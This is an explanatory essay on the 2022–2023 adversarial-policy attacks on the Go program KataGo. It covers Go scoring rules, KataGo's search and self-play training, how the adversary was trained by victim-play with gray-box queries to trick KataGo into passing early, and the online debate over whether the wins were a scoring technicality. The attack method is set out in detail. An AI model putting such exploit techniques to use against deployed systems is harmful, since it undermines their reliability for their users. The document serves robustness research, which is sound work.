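# Were the first adversarial wins against KataGo artifacts of the scoring rules or of weak search?

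## How Go games end and how KataGo chooses its moves

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu published it in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have since played against it and used it to analyse their games. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In November of that year, researchers reported that they had trained a program that loses to human amateurs but won almost every game against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes that program and a second one they trained later.

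Critics objected to the first result for two main reasons. The weak program won because KataGo passed too early, and that pass lost KataGo the game only under a computer scoring rule that people do not use. KataGo was also playing with little or no search, the looking ahead that gives it much of its strength. The second program does not rely on the early pass. It captures a large ring-shaped group of stones, and it beats KataGo even when KataGo searches far more.

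### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections, called points. Black goes first. On each turn, a player either places one stone on an empty point or passes. Stones never move once placed, but they can be removed from the board.

A stone's liberties are the empty points directly above, below, left and right of it. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, one on the side has three and one in the corner has two. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures the whole string and takes it off the board. Another rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, so players cannot capture and recapture the same stone forever.

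A group of stones is permanently safe if it has two eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that the group encloses. If a white group has only one eye, Black can fill all the liberties outside the group, then fill the eye, which removes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, Black can't fill either eye completely, because the last stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. Go players call such a group alive. They call stones dead if sensible play can't save them from capture, even while they are still on the board.

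### Counting the score

Territory is empty space that one player's stones surround. Under area scoring, the Chinese custom, a player counts their own stones on the board plus their territory. Under territory scoring, the Japanese custom, a player counts their territory plus the enemy stones they have captured. The two methods almost always produce the same winner. The games in this dispute used area scoring.

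White also receives bonus points, called komi, because Black has the advantage of moving first. The American Go Association's (AGA, 1991) *Concise Rules of Go* sets komi at 7.5 points, while Wang and colleagues fixed it at 6.5 for their test games. The half point prevents ties. With a komi of 6.5, if all 361 points on the board belong to one player or the other, Black needs at least 184 to win, since 184 to 177 is a lead of 7.

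A game ends when both players pass in a row. Passing makes sense once the players have settled all the borders, because a stone played inside one's own territory then gains nothing and a stone played inside the opponent's will normally die. Under territory scoring, a player who fills a point of their own territory loses that point. Under area scoring they lose nothing, because the point counts for its owner whether it is empty or occupied. So under area scoring, a player who is ahead can capture every dead stone without losing points, once nothing else on the board is worth a move.

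### How people finish a game

People seldom bother to capture every dead stone before ending the game. Under the AGA rules, after two passes the players try to agree which stones "could not escape capture if the game continued". They remove those stones as prisoners and count the score. If they disagree about a group, play resumes, and the opponent of whoever passed last moves first. The game ends when they agree, or when both players pass twice in succession without agreeing, in which case every stone still on the board counts as alive. Wang and colleagues describe much the same custom among human players and add that a referee may settle disagreements.

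An early pass therefore rarely loses a game between people. Suppose White passes with a few dead black stones still inside White's territory, Black passes too, and Black then claims that the stones are alive. Play resumes with White to move, and White captures them. White would lose the territory only by passing again after hearing Black's claim.

### The Tromp-Taylor rules

Two programs cannot have that discussion unless somebody writes a protocol for it, so computer Go needs a rule that determines the score from the board alone. The usual choice is the ten short rules by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which Tromp (2014) sets out in *The game of Go*. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player then scores one point for each of their own stones on the board and one for each empty point in a connected empty region that touches only their stones.

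Scores under the plain Tromp-Taylor rule can differ greatly from a human count. For example, White may have walled off a 40-point corner that contains one hopeless black stone. Two people would remove the stone and give White all 40 points. Under Tromp-Taylor, the stone scores one point for Black, and the 39 empty points score for nobody because they connect to each other and touch both colours. The dead stone therefore changes the result by 41 points. White could have prevented this, without losing any points, by capturing the stone before passing.

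In their comments on the rules, Tromp and Taylor allow the human custom as "a practical shortcut". Players may agree after two passes on which stones to remove, and the game ends with the board as it stands only after four passes. Taylor explains that the ten core rules are what a computer or a game theorist needs, and that the comments deal with the convenience and impatience of live players. Programs that play each other generally use the core rules without this option.

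KataGo can play under many rule sets, all of which end in an automatic count. Its version of the Tromp-Taylor rules removes dead stones only inside "pass-alive" territory, which is surrounded by stones that the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every turn. For territory scoring, *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (KataGo, 2021), the official rules page, specifies two cleanup phases after the first pair of passes. In the second, players receive a point for each move, which offsets the point they would normally lose by filling their own territory, so both sides can capture dead stones without losing points. Area scoring has no cleanup phase, so two passes end the game immediately.

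### The network and the search

KataGo largely follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a neural network with several outputs, two of which matter most for play. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move in a position. KataGo treats passing as a move with its own probability, so there are 362 options on a full-size board, the 361 points and the pass. The value network estimates the chance of winning from the same position. The two are branches of a single network and share most of their computation, but people commonly call them two networks.

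KataGo can play from the policy network alone. Normally it also runs a search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

1. The tree starts with only the current position.
2. The search walks down the tree from there. At each step it favours moves that have led to good value estimates so far and moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, with a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried.
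3. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, and the network evaluates it.
4. The new estimate goes into the averages for all the positions along the path, which changes where the next walk will go.

After a set number of search rounds, KataGo picks a move based on how much it explored each candidate. It usually plays the most explored move, though a "temperature" setting can add some randomness.

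The size of the search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With one visit, the tree holds only the current position and the policy network alone chooses the move, so "one visit" and "no search" mean the same thing.

Search also gives KataGo more information when it considers a pass. Two consecutive passes end the game. If the search tree includes a pass by KataGo and a pass in reply, the search evaluates that line using the actual result under the rules in force rather than the value network's estimate. Without search, KataGo has only the probability that its policy network learned to give to passing in similar positions.

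### Training by self-play

KataGo's network began with random play and no human games to copy. It learned from games against itself, in which the search chose the moves for both sides. Each finished game supplied two lessons. The value network learned to predict who won, and the policy network learned to imitate the search. Wu writes the quantity that training tries to make small as:

L = −c Σ z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ π(m) log π̂(m) + k‖θ‖²

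In the first term, r runs over the two outcomes, win and loss. z(r) is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other, ẑ(r) is the network's predicted probability of r, and c is a weight that Wu set to 1.5. In the second term, π(m) is the share of the search that went into move m, after some corrections, and π̂(m) is the policy network's probability for that move. The last term, with a very small k, keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. Wu added further terms that reward correct predictions of the final score and of each point's final owner, which made learning considerably faster.

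The second term makes the program stronger over time. Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search looks further ahead and uses 60 per cent of its visits on that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60 per cent. The next search starts from better suggestions and can use its visits to find a move that is better still.

This only works if the search is large enough to disagree with the network. The value network, by contrast, gets a single win or loss from each game, so it benefits from many games even if their quality is a little lower. As a compromise, Wu ran a full search on a quarter of the turns, at first up to 600 positions and later up to 1,000, and used only those turns as training data. On the other turns KataGo moved quickly, searching 100 positions at first and later 200. His main run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2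 million games. Volunteers later contributed computing power for much longer training, and Wang and colleagues say the network they attacked was trained on about 57 million games.

### Why self-play was supposed to remove weaknesses

A program that trains by playing against itself faces an opponent that improves whenever it does. If the program tends to make a certain mistake and its copy finds a way to exploit it, the copy wins, and training makes the mistake less likely. Easy exploits should therefore disappear early in training.

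In fictitious play, an idealised procedure that George Brown described in 1951, each side repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching. A player who follows such a strategy is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent, however specialised, can do better against it than perfect play allows.

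KataGo's training differs from this ideal because it never computes a best reply. Instead, it adjusts a network towards the results of a limited search, and the opponent is the same network, which tends to have the same gaps in its knowledge. In Wu's original run, a new version replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it, so this tested it only against a similar network. Go also has around 10^172 possible positions, so even 57 million games cover almost none of them, and the network has to generalise to the rest. There is no guarantee about how it will judge positions unlike those in its training, which are called "out of distribution". Wu did add random noise to the first move of each full search so that KataGo would sometimes try moves it rated poorly. This helps it find a surprising single move, but probably helps less with a long plan that looks bad until the last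 step.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without producing a stronger player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors has made no progress. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that in real games like Go, such cycles become less common as players get stronger, so a very strong player should beat nearly everyone weaker. On that view, an amateur-level program should have no chance against KataGo.

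### What an adversarial policy is

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues call the trained player the adversary and its opponent the victim. They took the set-up from work on simulated robots that Gleave and others published in 2020. Like any Go player, the adversary can only place a stone or pass on its turn. Some other attacks tamper with a program's input or add stones to the board that neither player chose to place.

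The adversary's advantage comes from preparation. The victim is frozen, meaning its network no longer changes, and the adversary can play any number of games against it. The adversary can also query the victim's network on any position and use the output to predict the victim's next move, but it cannot read the network's parameters. Security researchers call this gray-box access. It is a modest assumption for KataGo, since anyone can download the program and run it. A commercial Go program would allow the same access if customers could run it freely.

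Wang and colleagues did not want to count a program as an attack if it beat KataGo just by playing better Go. They therefore tracked how much computing the adversary needed as well as how often it won, and they looked for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. In their experiments, human amateurs completed the loop.

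## The November 2022 attack and its authors' case for it

The project began with a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, built by hand so that Black could win with a plan a beginner could follow. Black's stones stand in several separate columns. If White plays between two columns, Black joins them at once; otherwise Black joins any two. Once all the columns connect, they enclose a large white group, which Black captures. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black in 48 per cent of games and won by only half a point in another 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the plan is hard for KataGo because it takes many moves and a single missed reply ruins it.

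KataGo would not necessarily let an opponent build such a position in a real game, so the team tried to train a player that could start from an empty board and steer KataGo into trouble. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported the result in November 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* and presented it at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

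### Training against a frozen KataGo

The pass adversary learned from games against the frozen KataGo network instead of against itself, a procedure the authors call victim-play. Its training was otherwise mostly the same as KataGo's, but the adversary learned only from positions on its own turns. Positions from KataGo's turns would have taught it to play like KataGo instead of exploiting it.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, while the KataGo networks it played had 20 or 40 larger blocks. Evaluating one position takes about 48 times as much computing with a 40-block KataGo network as with the adversary's. The team started the adversary's network with random parameters because gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's, and because they thought a random start would push training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing another strong Go player.

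A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and a program that always loses learns little from the result. The extra predictions in KataGo's training method, such as who will own each point, let the adversary learn something even from its defeats. The team also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. These were six checkpoints, which are snapshots of the network that KataGo's developers publish from throughout its training, and all six played without search. The adversary moved on to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games.

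The first opponent, the best 20-block KataGo network, was strong at ordinary Go, but without search it lost every game to a simple script that placed stones at random. An untrained adversary might therefore win some games early on. The last opponent was the strongest KataGo network that had played enough rated games for a reliable estimate of its strength.

The adversary trained for 34 million steps, about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 12 billion used to train this final victim, and played about 92,000 games. Wang and colleagues later estimated that this training took about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, compared with at least 15,881 days for KataGo.

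### How the adversary predicts KataGo's replies

KataGo's search uses its own policy network to suggest moves for both sides, which makes sense in self-play. An adversary that searched the same way would model its opponent as a copy of itself and could not reliably predict mistakes peculiar to KataGo, so the team changed the adversary's search.

On the adversary's turns, the search works in the usual way. From a position x, it follows the move to the position c with the highest value of:

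V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate of the adversary's chances in the positions examined after that move, and p(c) is the probability the adversary's policy network assigns to the move. S(x) and S(c) count the positions examined so far from x and c onwards. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves that look promising but that it has rarely tried.

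In the sampling version, the adversary's search picks KataGo's moves at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. If the network gives a pass a probability of 80 per cent in some position, about four in five of the walks that reach that position continue with KataGo passing. The adversary can then pass too and end the game. If it would win the count, those walks raise the average for every move that led there. The search therefore steers the adversary towards positions where it is ahead on the board and KataGo is likely to pass.

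The counts and averages leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has already ended, probably because the adversary's network has never trained on such positions. By default, KataGo rotates and reflects the board, evaluates several of these copies and averages the results. Doing this could take up to eight times as much computation per prediction. The basic sampling version skips it, though the team also built a variant that includes it.

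Sampling models KataGo well when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates a KataGo that searches. The team therefore wrote a recursive version, which runs a complete KataGo search at every position where KataGo is to move. This version still cannot predict every move, because KataGo's search is partly random, and it needs far more computation. If the adversary makes 200 visits per move and KataGo makes 64, about half of the adversary's visits fall on KataGo's turns, and each of those requires 64 network evaluations. The total is 100 × 64 + 100, or 6,500 evaluations per move, compared with 200 for sampling. The team trained the pass adversary with the sampling version at 600 visits and used the recursive version only in some of the later tests against KataGo with search.

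### How the games went

The pass adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. In the 2023 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported a new set of games, in which the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048.

The team describes a typical game in *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website. The adversary takes a corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. The adversary also scatters weak stones through KataGo's much larger area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo rates the game as won and passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, and the game ends.

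Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its whole corner, while its scattered stones keep KataGo from scoring most of the empty space elsewhere. The games averaged 95 moves, so each side had placed fewer than 50 stones on a board of 361 points. Most of KataGo's area was therefore still empty when it stopped playing, and the adversary's stones could deny it those points.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move in every game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. The network predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, which would mean owning about 250 of the board's 361 points, but KataGo was one move from losing by an average of about 86. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost every game,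 so the pass had decided the original games.

KataGo's forecast would be about right if people were counting the score, and the first big objection to the attack was that the computer count was unfair. The authors read the forecast as an error about the rules in force. They suggest that KataGo's value network had no good basis for judging the adversary's games because they were so unlike the games it had trained on. The adversary's much smaller network did learn to judge them. On the adversary's second-to-last move, that network's predictions of the score were typically off by less than 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 220. The comparison favors the adversary, which had trained on tens of thousands of games of this kind, but it shows that the positions are not too complicated for a network of this type to score.

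### Two games against a near-beginner

Tony Wang, one of the two lead authors, played the pass adversary himself to check that it was not simply a strong player. He is a novice, weaker than 20 kyu. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he won by 314.5 points as White and by 253.5 points as Black. The games took 428 and 473 moves, at least twice as many as a typical professional game, so he evidently kept playing long after KataGo would have passed.

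Wang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this test. The adversary's search still used KataGo's policy network to model its opponent, so it predicted replies, including passes, that a person would not make. A version with an accurate model of Wang might have played better, but the authors expect it would still have lost, because Wang knew not to pass too early.

The two games are good evidence that the adversary is weak at Go in general, even though the sample is small and Wang knew exactly how the adversary wins. It lost nearly the whole board to a beginner, and a player with real skill would not do that just because it had guessed some of his moves wrongly. The games cannot show how serious a weakness the adversary found in KataGo, because someone who waits to pass avoids the trap completely.

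### Could a simple script do the same?

The adversary's games look crude, and the authors wanted to know whether its strategy was as simple as it appeared. They wrote four scripts inspired by its play:

- Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can.
- Spiral also starts at the edge but places its stones in a fixed anticlockwise order.
- Random plays any legal move.
- Mirror copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

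If KataGo passes at a moment when the script is ahead under the computer count, the script passes too and wins.

Edge did best, winning 45 per cent of its games as White against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. The scripts almost never won as Black, because their wins usually depended on White's komi. The likely reason is that scattered stones can deny KataGo territory but gain none for the script. Both sides then have roughly the same number of stones on the board, and komi decides the game. The trained adversary also secures a corner of its own, so it wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

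Wang also tried to copy the adversary's play by hand. He failed against KataGo with the settings used in the experiments, but he beat NeuralZ06, a KataGo bot on the online Go server KGS that plays without search, by 18.5 points under the Tromp-Taylor rules. NeuralZ06 had friendlyPassOk switched on, an option that makes KataGo more willing to pass. The team had switched it off for all of its own training and test games.

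The authors concluded that the adversary might be doing something subtler than its simple strategy suggests, perhaps arranging its stones in patterns that KataGo's network misjudges. A few attempts by one novice are weak support for this. The adversary's close fit to its final victim is a better clue. By the end of training it won only about 22 per cent of games against the first network in the curriculum, which lost every game to random stones, so it had evidently learned when one particular network would pass. But Edge, a script with no knowledge of KataGo, beat KataGo's policy network in 45 per cent of its games as White, which counts against a purely subtle explanation. Part of the weakness must have been quite broad.

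### Why the authors thought it mattered

The authors' main claim was that AI systems in general can become extremely good at a task on average and still fail badly when an opponent looks for their weak points. They wrote in the workshop abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that normally superhuman systems "may still be less robust than humans". They warned that a similar failure in automated trading or a self-driving car could have dire consequences.

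Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be difficult to break. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, wrote in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that KataGo is highly capable and that its training should already have made it resist opponents that try to exploit it. If such a system had a serious weakness, he argued, systems with less demanding training probably did too. Wang and colleagues added that, as far as they knew, none of KataGo's many users had noticed the weakness they found.

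Another author made the argument about self-play in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. Given enough computation, KataGo's search finds that passing would lose, and KataGo plays on. Its policy network learns by imitating its search, so the network had been trained to avoid this mistake. The author therefore called the attack "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network". A commenter replied that such positions may be so rare in KataGo's self-play that the network seldom had a chance to learn from them. The authors' explanation for KataGo's false confidence, that the games were unlike its training, supports the commenter's point. It also supports the authors' broader claim, because it means that millions of self-play games had left a gap that an opponent could find with a tiny fraction of the computing.

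The authors also had to explain why KataGo without search mattered, since people rarely use it that way. In the thread started by xutw21, Gleave agreed that limited search was unrealistic but said it did happen. Bots on KGS play from the policy network alone and regularly beat strong players. In a KGS ranking that the paper reproduces, three such bots stood between 31st and 35th, among some of Europe's best players, although people may take online games less seriously than tournaments. Gleave also mentioned AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which acts without search.

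He made a broader version of this argument to David Wu, KataGo's creator. Posting as ARGleave, he wrote that larger neural networks such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were attracting far more money and attention than search-based methods. He argued that a professional-level policy network losing from winning positions was evidence against the tempting assumption that a network with human-level average performance would also be as robust as a human. He thought this was so even if search could prevent such losses in KataGo.

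Wang and colleagues wrote that their results did not show how common such weaknesses are, and that Go might be easier to attack than other games. A Go program can lose by passing too soon, whereas checkmate ends a chess game automatically. Gleave said the team planned to try a similar attack on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that also learned through self-play. He also conceded in the Reddit thread that assuming a frozen victim favoured the attacker, since many real systems might learn from a defeat and avoid repeating it.

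## The objection that KataGo lost only on a scoring technicality

Many Go players who reviewed the published games thought that KataGo had won them. In the examples they discussed, KataGo played White, and the adversary's scattered black stones had no realistic way to survive. These players concluded that the researchers had exploited a scoring rule rather than beaten KataGo at Go.

### How the games looked to Go players

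In the Reddit thread started by xutw21, Dendriform1491 defended KataGo's pass. The commenter argued that White had no reason to keep playing because the scattered black stones were surrounded, had no space to make eyes, and were therefore dead. The commenter blamed the result on "a defect in counting". Another commenter, new_name_who_dis_, said they might have passed there too, told the opponent that both of them knew the stones were dead, and resumed play if the opponent disagreed. Bitter_Ad_7063, who claimed to be 6 dan, a strong amateur rank, said they had never heard of the ruleset and called the research an insult to the Go community.

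The reaction was similar in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS), where people play each other and bots. The original poster worried that players would copy the trick to raise their ranks. Others replied that OGS does not offer Tromp-Taylor rules and that all of its rulesets include a phase for removing dead stones. One poster found that the site scored the example game correctly under Chinese rules. Someone argued in a later post that the researchers had not really beaten KataGo and that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset".

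A commenter on LessWrong compared the attack to announcing that five stones in a row wins the game. A simple program could then beat KataGo because KataGo would not try to stop it, and nobody would learn anything about KataGo's skill at Go.

Together these comments make a serious argument. When people play Go, they agree at the end which stones are dead, and under Chinese, Japanese or AGA rules KataGo wins the published games. A strong human playing White would probably also pass, with nothing left to gain. The adversary doesn't have to save its scattered stones or threaten White's. It only has to be ahead on a count made without that agreement, so on this view it is playing a different game from KataGo.

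### One board counted four ways

An invented board shows how much depends on the count. KataGo is White, the adversary is Black, and komi is 6.5. The 361 points divide up like this:

- 20 black stones wall off a corner that contains 70 empty points.
- 15 stray black stones sit in White's area.
- White has 60 stones.
- White's area also has 196 empty points, all of them in regions that touch a stray black stone.

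If two people finish this game, they agree that the 15 stray stones are dead and remove them. White then has 60 stones and 211 empty points, or 277.5 points with komi. Black has 90, so White wins by 187.5.

Territory scoring gives almost the same margin. If Black has played 61 stones, one more than White, and White has captured 26 of them, White has 211 points of territory, 41 prisoners and komi. That totals 258.5 against Black's 70, so White wins by 188.5.

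If the stray stones stay on the board, the 196 empty points in White's area touch both colours and count for nobody, so White scores 66.5. Black scores 105, from all 35 stones and the 70 points in the corner, and wins by 38.5. Leaving the stray stones on the board changes the margin by 226 points, of which 196 come from the empty points that White can no longer count.

The strict count can work against Black just as easily. If White places a single stone in Black's corner, the other 69 empty points there touch both colours and count for neither player. Black's score falls to 35 and White's rises to 67.5, so White wins by 32.5 if both players then pass. The white stone would be as dead as Black's stray stones, and Black could play on to capture it, but Black could no longer win just by passing.

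KataGo's training and these games both used modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which remove dead stones from pass-alive territory before counting. If all of White's area were pass-alive, KataGo's program would remove the 15 stray stones and White would win by 187.5 points, as it would in a game between people.

| How the board is counted | Black | White, with komi | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| People remove the stray stones | 90 | 277.5 | White by 187.5 |
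| The board as it stands | 105 | 66.5 | Black by 38.5 |
| Modified rules, if White's area were pass-alive | 90 | 277.5 | White by 187.5 |
| The board as it stands, plus a white stone in Black's corner | 35 | 67.5 | White by 32.5 |

Whether KataGo faced the wrong rules therefore depends on whether its area in the published games was pass-alive.

### What counts as pass-alive

KataGo finds pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited free moves, using an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. For White's stones, it works as follows:

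1. List White's strings and the regions between them. A region is a connected area with no white stones in it, though it may contain black ones.
2. Call a region vital to a string if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that string.
3. Cross out every string that has fewer than two vital regions.
4. Cross out every region that borders a crossed-out string.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The strings that remain are pass-alive.

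The two vital regions do the work of two eyes.

Under KataGo's official rules, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, a region is White's pass-alive territory if every white string on its border is pass-alive and at most one point in the region has no pass-alive white stone next to it. Black cannot live inside such a region, because a living group needs two eyes and Black can only make an eye on a point that does not touch a pass-alive white stone.

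Even small open areas fail this test. In a four-by-four square of empty points inside a solid ring of pass-alive white stones, the 12 outer points touch the ring, but the four in the middle touch no white stone, and the definition allows only one such point. Two human players would give White the whole square, but if it held a dead black stone, KataGo's rules would leave that stone on the board.

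The areas that KataGo had surrounded in the published games were much larger and mostly empty. In one that Gleave described in the thread started by xutw21, Black could surround and capture White's stones if White kept passing. White would easily prevent this in a real game, but the definition of pass-alive territory assumes that White never moves. KataGo's program therefore had no such territory to clear there, and the modified rules gave the same result as the plain ones. On the invented board, that result is a win for Black by 38.5 points.

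### The argument over one sentence in the KataGo paper

The KataGo paper says its training games used Tromp-Taylor rules "modified to not require capturing stones within pass-alive territory". Gleave quoted this sentence on Reddit to show that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the test. Several critics took it as evidence of the opposite, that KataGo had learned under rules that removed dead stones for it and had then lost under rules that did not.

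Kellin Pelrine, a researcher at McGill University and an expert Go player, was one of them. In the thread started by xutw21, he first asked how anyone knew that KataGo had learned to play out the captures, since a list of supported rules did not show what its training games had been like. He also thought a person could easily copy the attack, so he suspected that its real target was the documentation or implementation of the rules. After Gleave quoted the sentence, Pelrine decided that the change it described was "100% of the exploit".

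Gleave replied that the adversary's program was a copy of KataGo with the scoring code unchanged, and that this code had scored the games. The team's comparison scripts kept their own score, which the team checked against KataGo's. Gleave also explained that the definition of pass-alive was stricter than Pelrine had thought. Pelrine had taken it to mean a group that no single move could capture or break.

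Pelrine then noticed that, under the exact definition, Black's corner wasn't pass-alive either, so perhaps neither side had any territory and White should win on komi. Gleave explained that pass-alive status only determines which enemy stones the program removes before counting. Black's corner contained no white stones, so its empty points counted for Black anyway. A single white stone there would have stopped them from counting.

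This changed Pelrine's mind. He wrote that there was now a lot of evidence for "something more than just an exploit against the rules". He had also noticed places in the games where two black moves in a row would capture something and change which stones were safe. These were local situations that could come up in a real game. Pelrine later joined the project as its Go expert and co-authored the next version of the paper.

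At least one critic on LessWrong changed position in the same way. The critic had commented that the attack would fail under the rules KataGo trained with and that the authors had probably made an oversight. After looking up the definition of pass-alive, the critic added a correction saying that the authors were right. The critic had asked whether the dead black stones were pass-alive, when the white stones around them were the ones that mattered. Those white stones were not pass-alive either, so the conclusion was still correct.

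### Was KataGo passing to be polite?

Another possible explanation, which ThatSpysASpy suggested on Reddit, was that KataGo's developers had encouraged it to stop early because people would get very annoyed with a program that kept playing after it had clearly won.

KataGo does have features of this kind. One of its network's outputs predicts which stones are dead, and KataGo uses these predictions to propose stones for removal on online servers. The friendlyPassOk option makes it more willing to pass when simple tests suggest the game is nearly over. Wu also describes a tiny bias towards passing that slightly shortens the end of a game when passing and playing on would lead to the same score.

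Wang and colleagues accept that the explanation sounds plausible, but their games did not use the human-friendly features. Most of the games used KataGo's match command, which plays KataGo networks against each other and does not support those features. For a smaller number of games, including those against people and other Go programs, they used a different interface and disabled the features. Gleave said on Reddit that they had also disabled the passing bonuses. The tiny bias would be a poor explanation in any case, because on a board like the invented one White gives up 226 points by passing instead of capturing the stray stones.

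Tony Wang's attempt to copy the adversary by hand fits this reply, since it worked only against NeuralZ06, the bot with friendlyPassOk switched on. His limited success also counts against Pelrine's early suspicion that anyone could easily copy the attack. NeuralZ06 used an earlier network about 10 Elo points weaker than the one in the experiments, but that gap would give the stronger network only about 51 wins in 100 games, so the passing option is a more likely reason for his success.

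The critics were right about the game against NeuralZ06. NeuralZ06 was configured for human opponents and was playing on a server where players agree on dead stones before counting. The team rescored the final board under Tromp-Taylor rules because they couldn't automate the server's rules. The main experiments don't have this problem, because KataGo was set to play by the same rules used to score the games.

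### What the network predicted after passing

In the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo forecast a win by 134.5 points on average, which was about 221 points off from the average loss it faced. This error is close to the 226-point gap between the human count and the strict count on the invented board.

The forecasts had a standard deviation of 27.9 points across games. Even a forecast two standard deviations below the average would have been for a win by nearly 79 points, so a network with somewhat lower forecasts would have made the same mistake.

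A high forecast for White is reasonable only while White is still playing and can capture the stray stones to end up far ahead. Once White has passed, Black can end the game with another pass, so the network should have given a large Black win a high probability. It did not, even though one of its inputs showed which rules were in force.

When KataGo searches even a little, it applies the strict count correctly and plays on. The program therefore had the right rule. Critics could say that the network had learned to count like a person, but only its immediate judgement resembled a human count. This could be tested directly by showing the network the same position with the rules input set to area scoring and to territory scoring, then comparing its forecasts and its probability of passing.

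Another possible explanation, which Pelrine raised in the thread started by xutw21, is that KataGo also passed early in games against itself when this cost it points but not the win. Gleave thought this was possible, because KataGo's main goal is to win and it may give up points when it seems far ahead. Such a habit would do little harm in self-play, but it could lose KataGo the game against an opponent that had arranged to be ahead on the strict count.

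A LessWrong commenter watched KataGo play one game against itself under area scoring and thought it captured only as many stones as it needed to win comfortably. Another commenter objected that KataGo also prefers to win by more points, so it should capture dead stones whenever that would change the score. One game isn't enough to settle this, and a pass that leaves the score unchanged isn't evidence of the habit Pelrine had in mind.

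### How much practice KataGo had with these rules

The Reddit commenter Background-Try3987 said that KataGo did not know it was playing under Tromp-Taylor rules. In one sense this is wrong, because, as Wu explains, the network receives the rules and komi as inputs along with the stones. It could in principle learn to pass under territory scoring and keep playing in the same position under area scoring.

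KataGo also trained under many rule sets. According to Wang and colleagues, its training games used area or territory scoring at random, and several other rules varied, including those on repeated positions and on capturing one's own stones. Komi followed a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. Modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common as any other combination.

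Wu privately told the team that he roughly estimated modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up "a few %" of the training data. The share was about 10 per cent, or as much as 20 per cent, with the inclusion of versions whose differences should not matter here, such as those in the rules on self-capture. Three per cent of KataGo's training games would be about 1.7 million, and 20 per cent more than 11 million.

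These figures may understate how often an early pass could be dangerous. One of the paper's authors wrote on LessWrong that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. An early pass could therefore also have lost games under other kinds of area scoring in its training. The comparison with five in a row also fails, because KataGo had code, an input and training games for the scoring rule at issue but none of these for five in a row.

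KataGo could have played millions of games under the strict scoring rule and still learned little about this danger. To learn it, the network needed positions in which one side dominated the board by human standards but was behind on the strict count because it had left stray stones uncaptured. Background-Try3987 argued that such positions would almost never come up in self-play. The losing side has no reason to pass, so it keeps playing until the board is nearly full. By then the winner has captured most of the dead stones, so the strict count and the human count would agree.

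Training games under territory scoring may have made the problem worse. In those games, passing with dead stones on the board is usually safe because of the cleanup phases. The network may have seen many positions where passing was correct and few where it was disastrous, with the rules input as one of the only ways to tell them apart. This would explain the early passes without any mistake in the scoring code, but it is a guess about what the network learned.

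The argument on LessWrong was about a similar distinction, between KataGo's code and its network. One of the paper's authors said that training had made KataGo aware of the technicality. A commenter replied that its programmers, not its training, had done so. The code can count the board exactly, but the network has only the tendencies it learned from examples, and the commenter admitted not knowing how rare the relevant examples were.

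That reply weakens the paper's claim that KataGo had trained to avoid this exact failure, but it does not support the earlier charge that KataGo was tested under unfamiliar rules. The adversary and KataGo played under the same rules, which KataGo had used in training, and KataGo's own code decided who won.

### A loss that a game between people would not record

The rest of the objection is correct. If the players can agree on which stones are dead, or can resume play, the adversary no longer wins, even though KataGo's network is unchanged. The pass adversary's record is therefore poor evidence that KataGo misjudges life and death on the board, but much better evidence that its network can fail to account for a consequence of the rules it receives as input.

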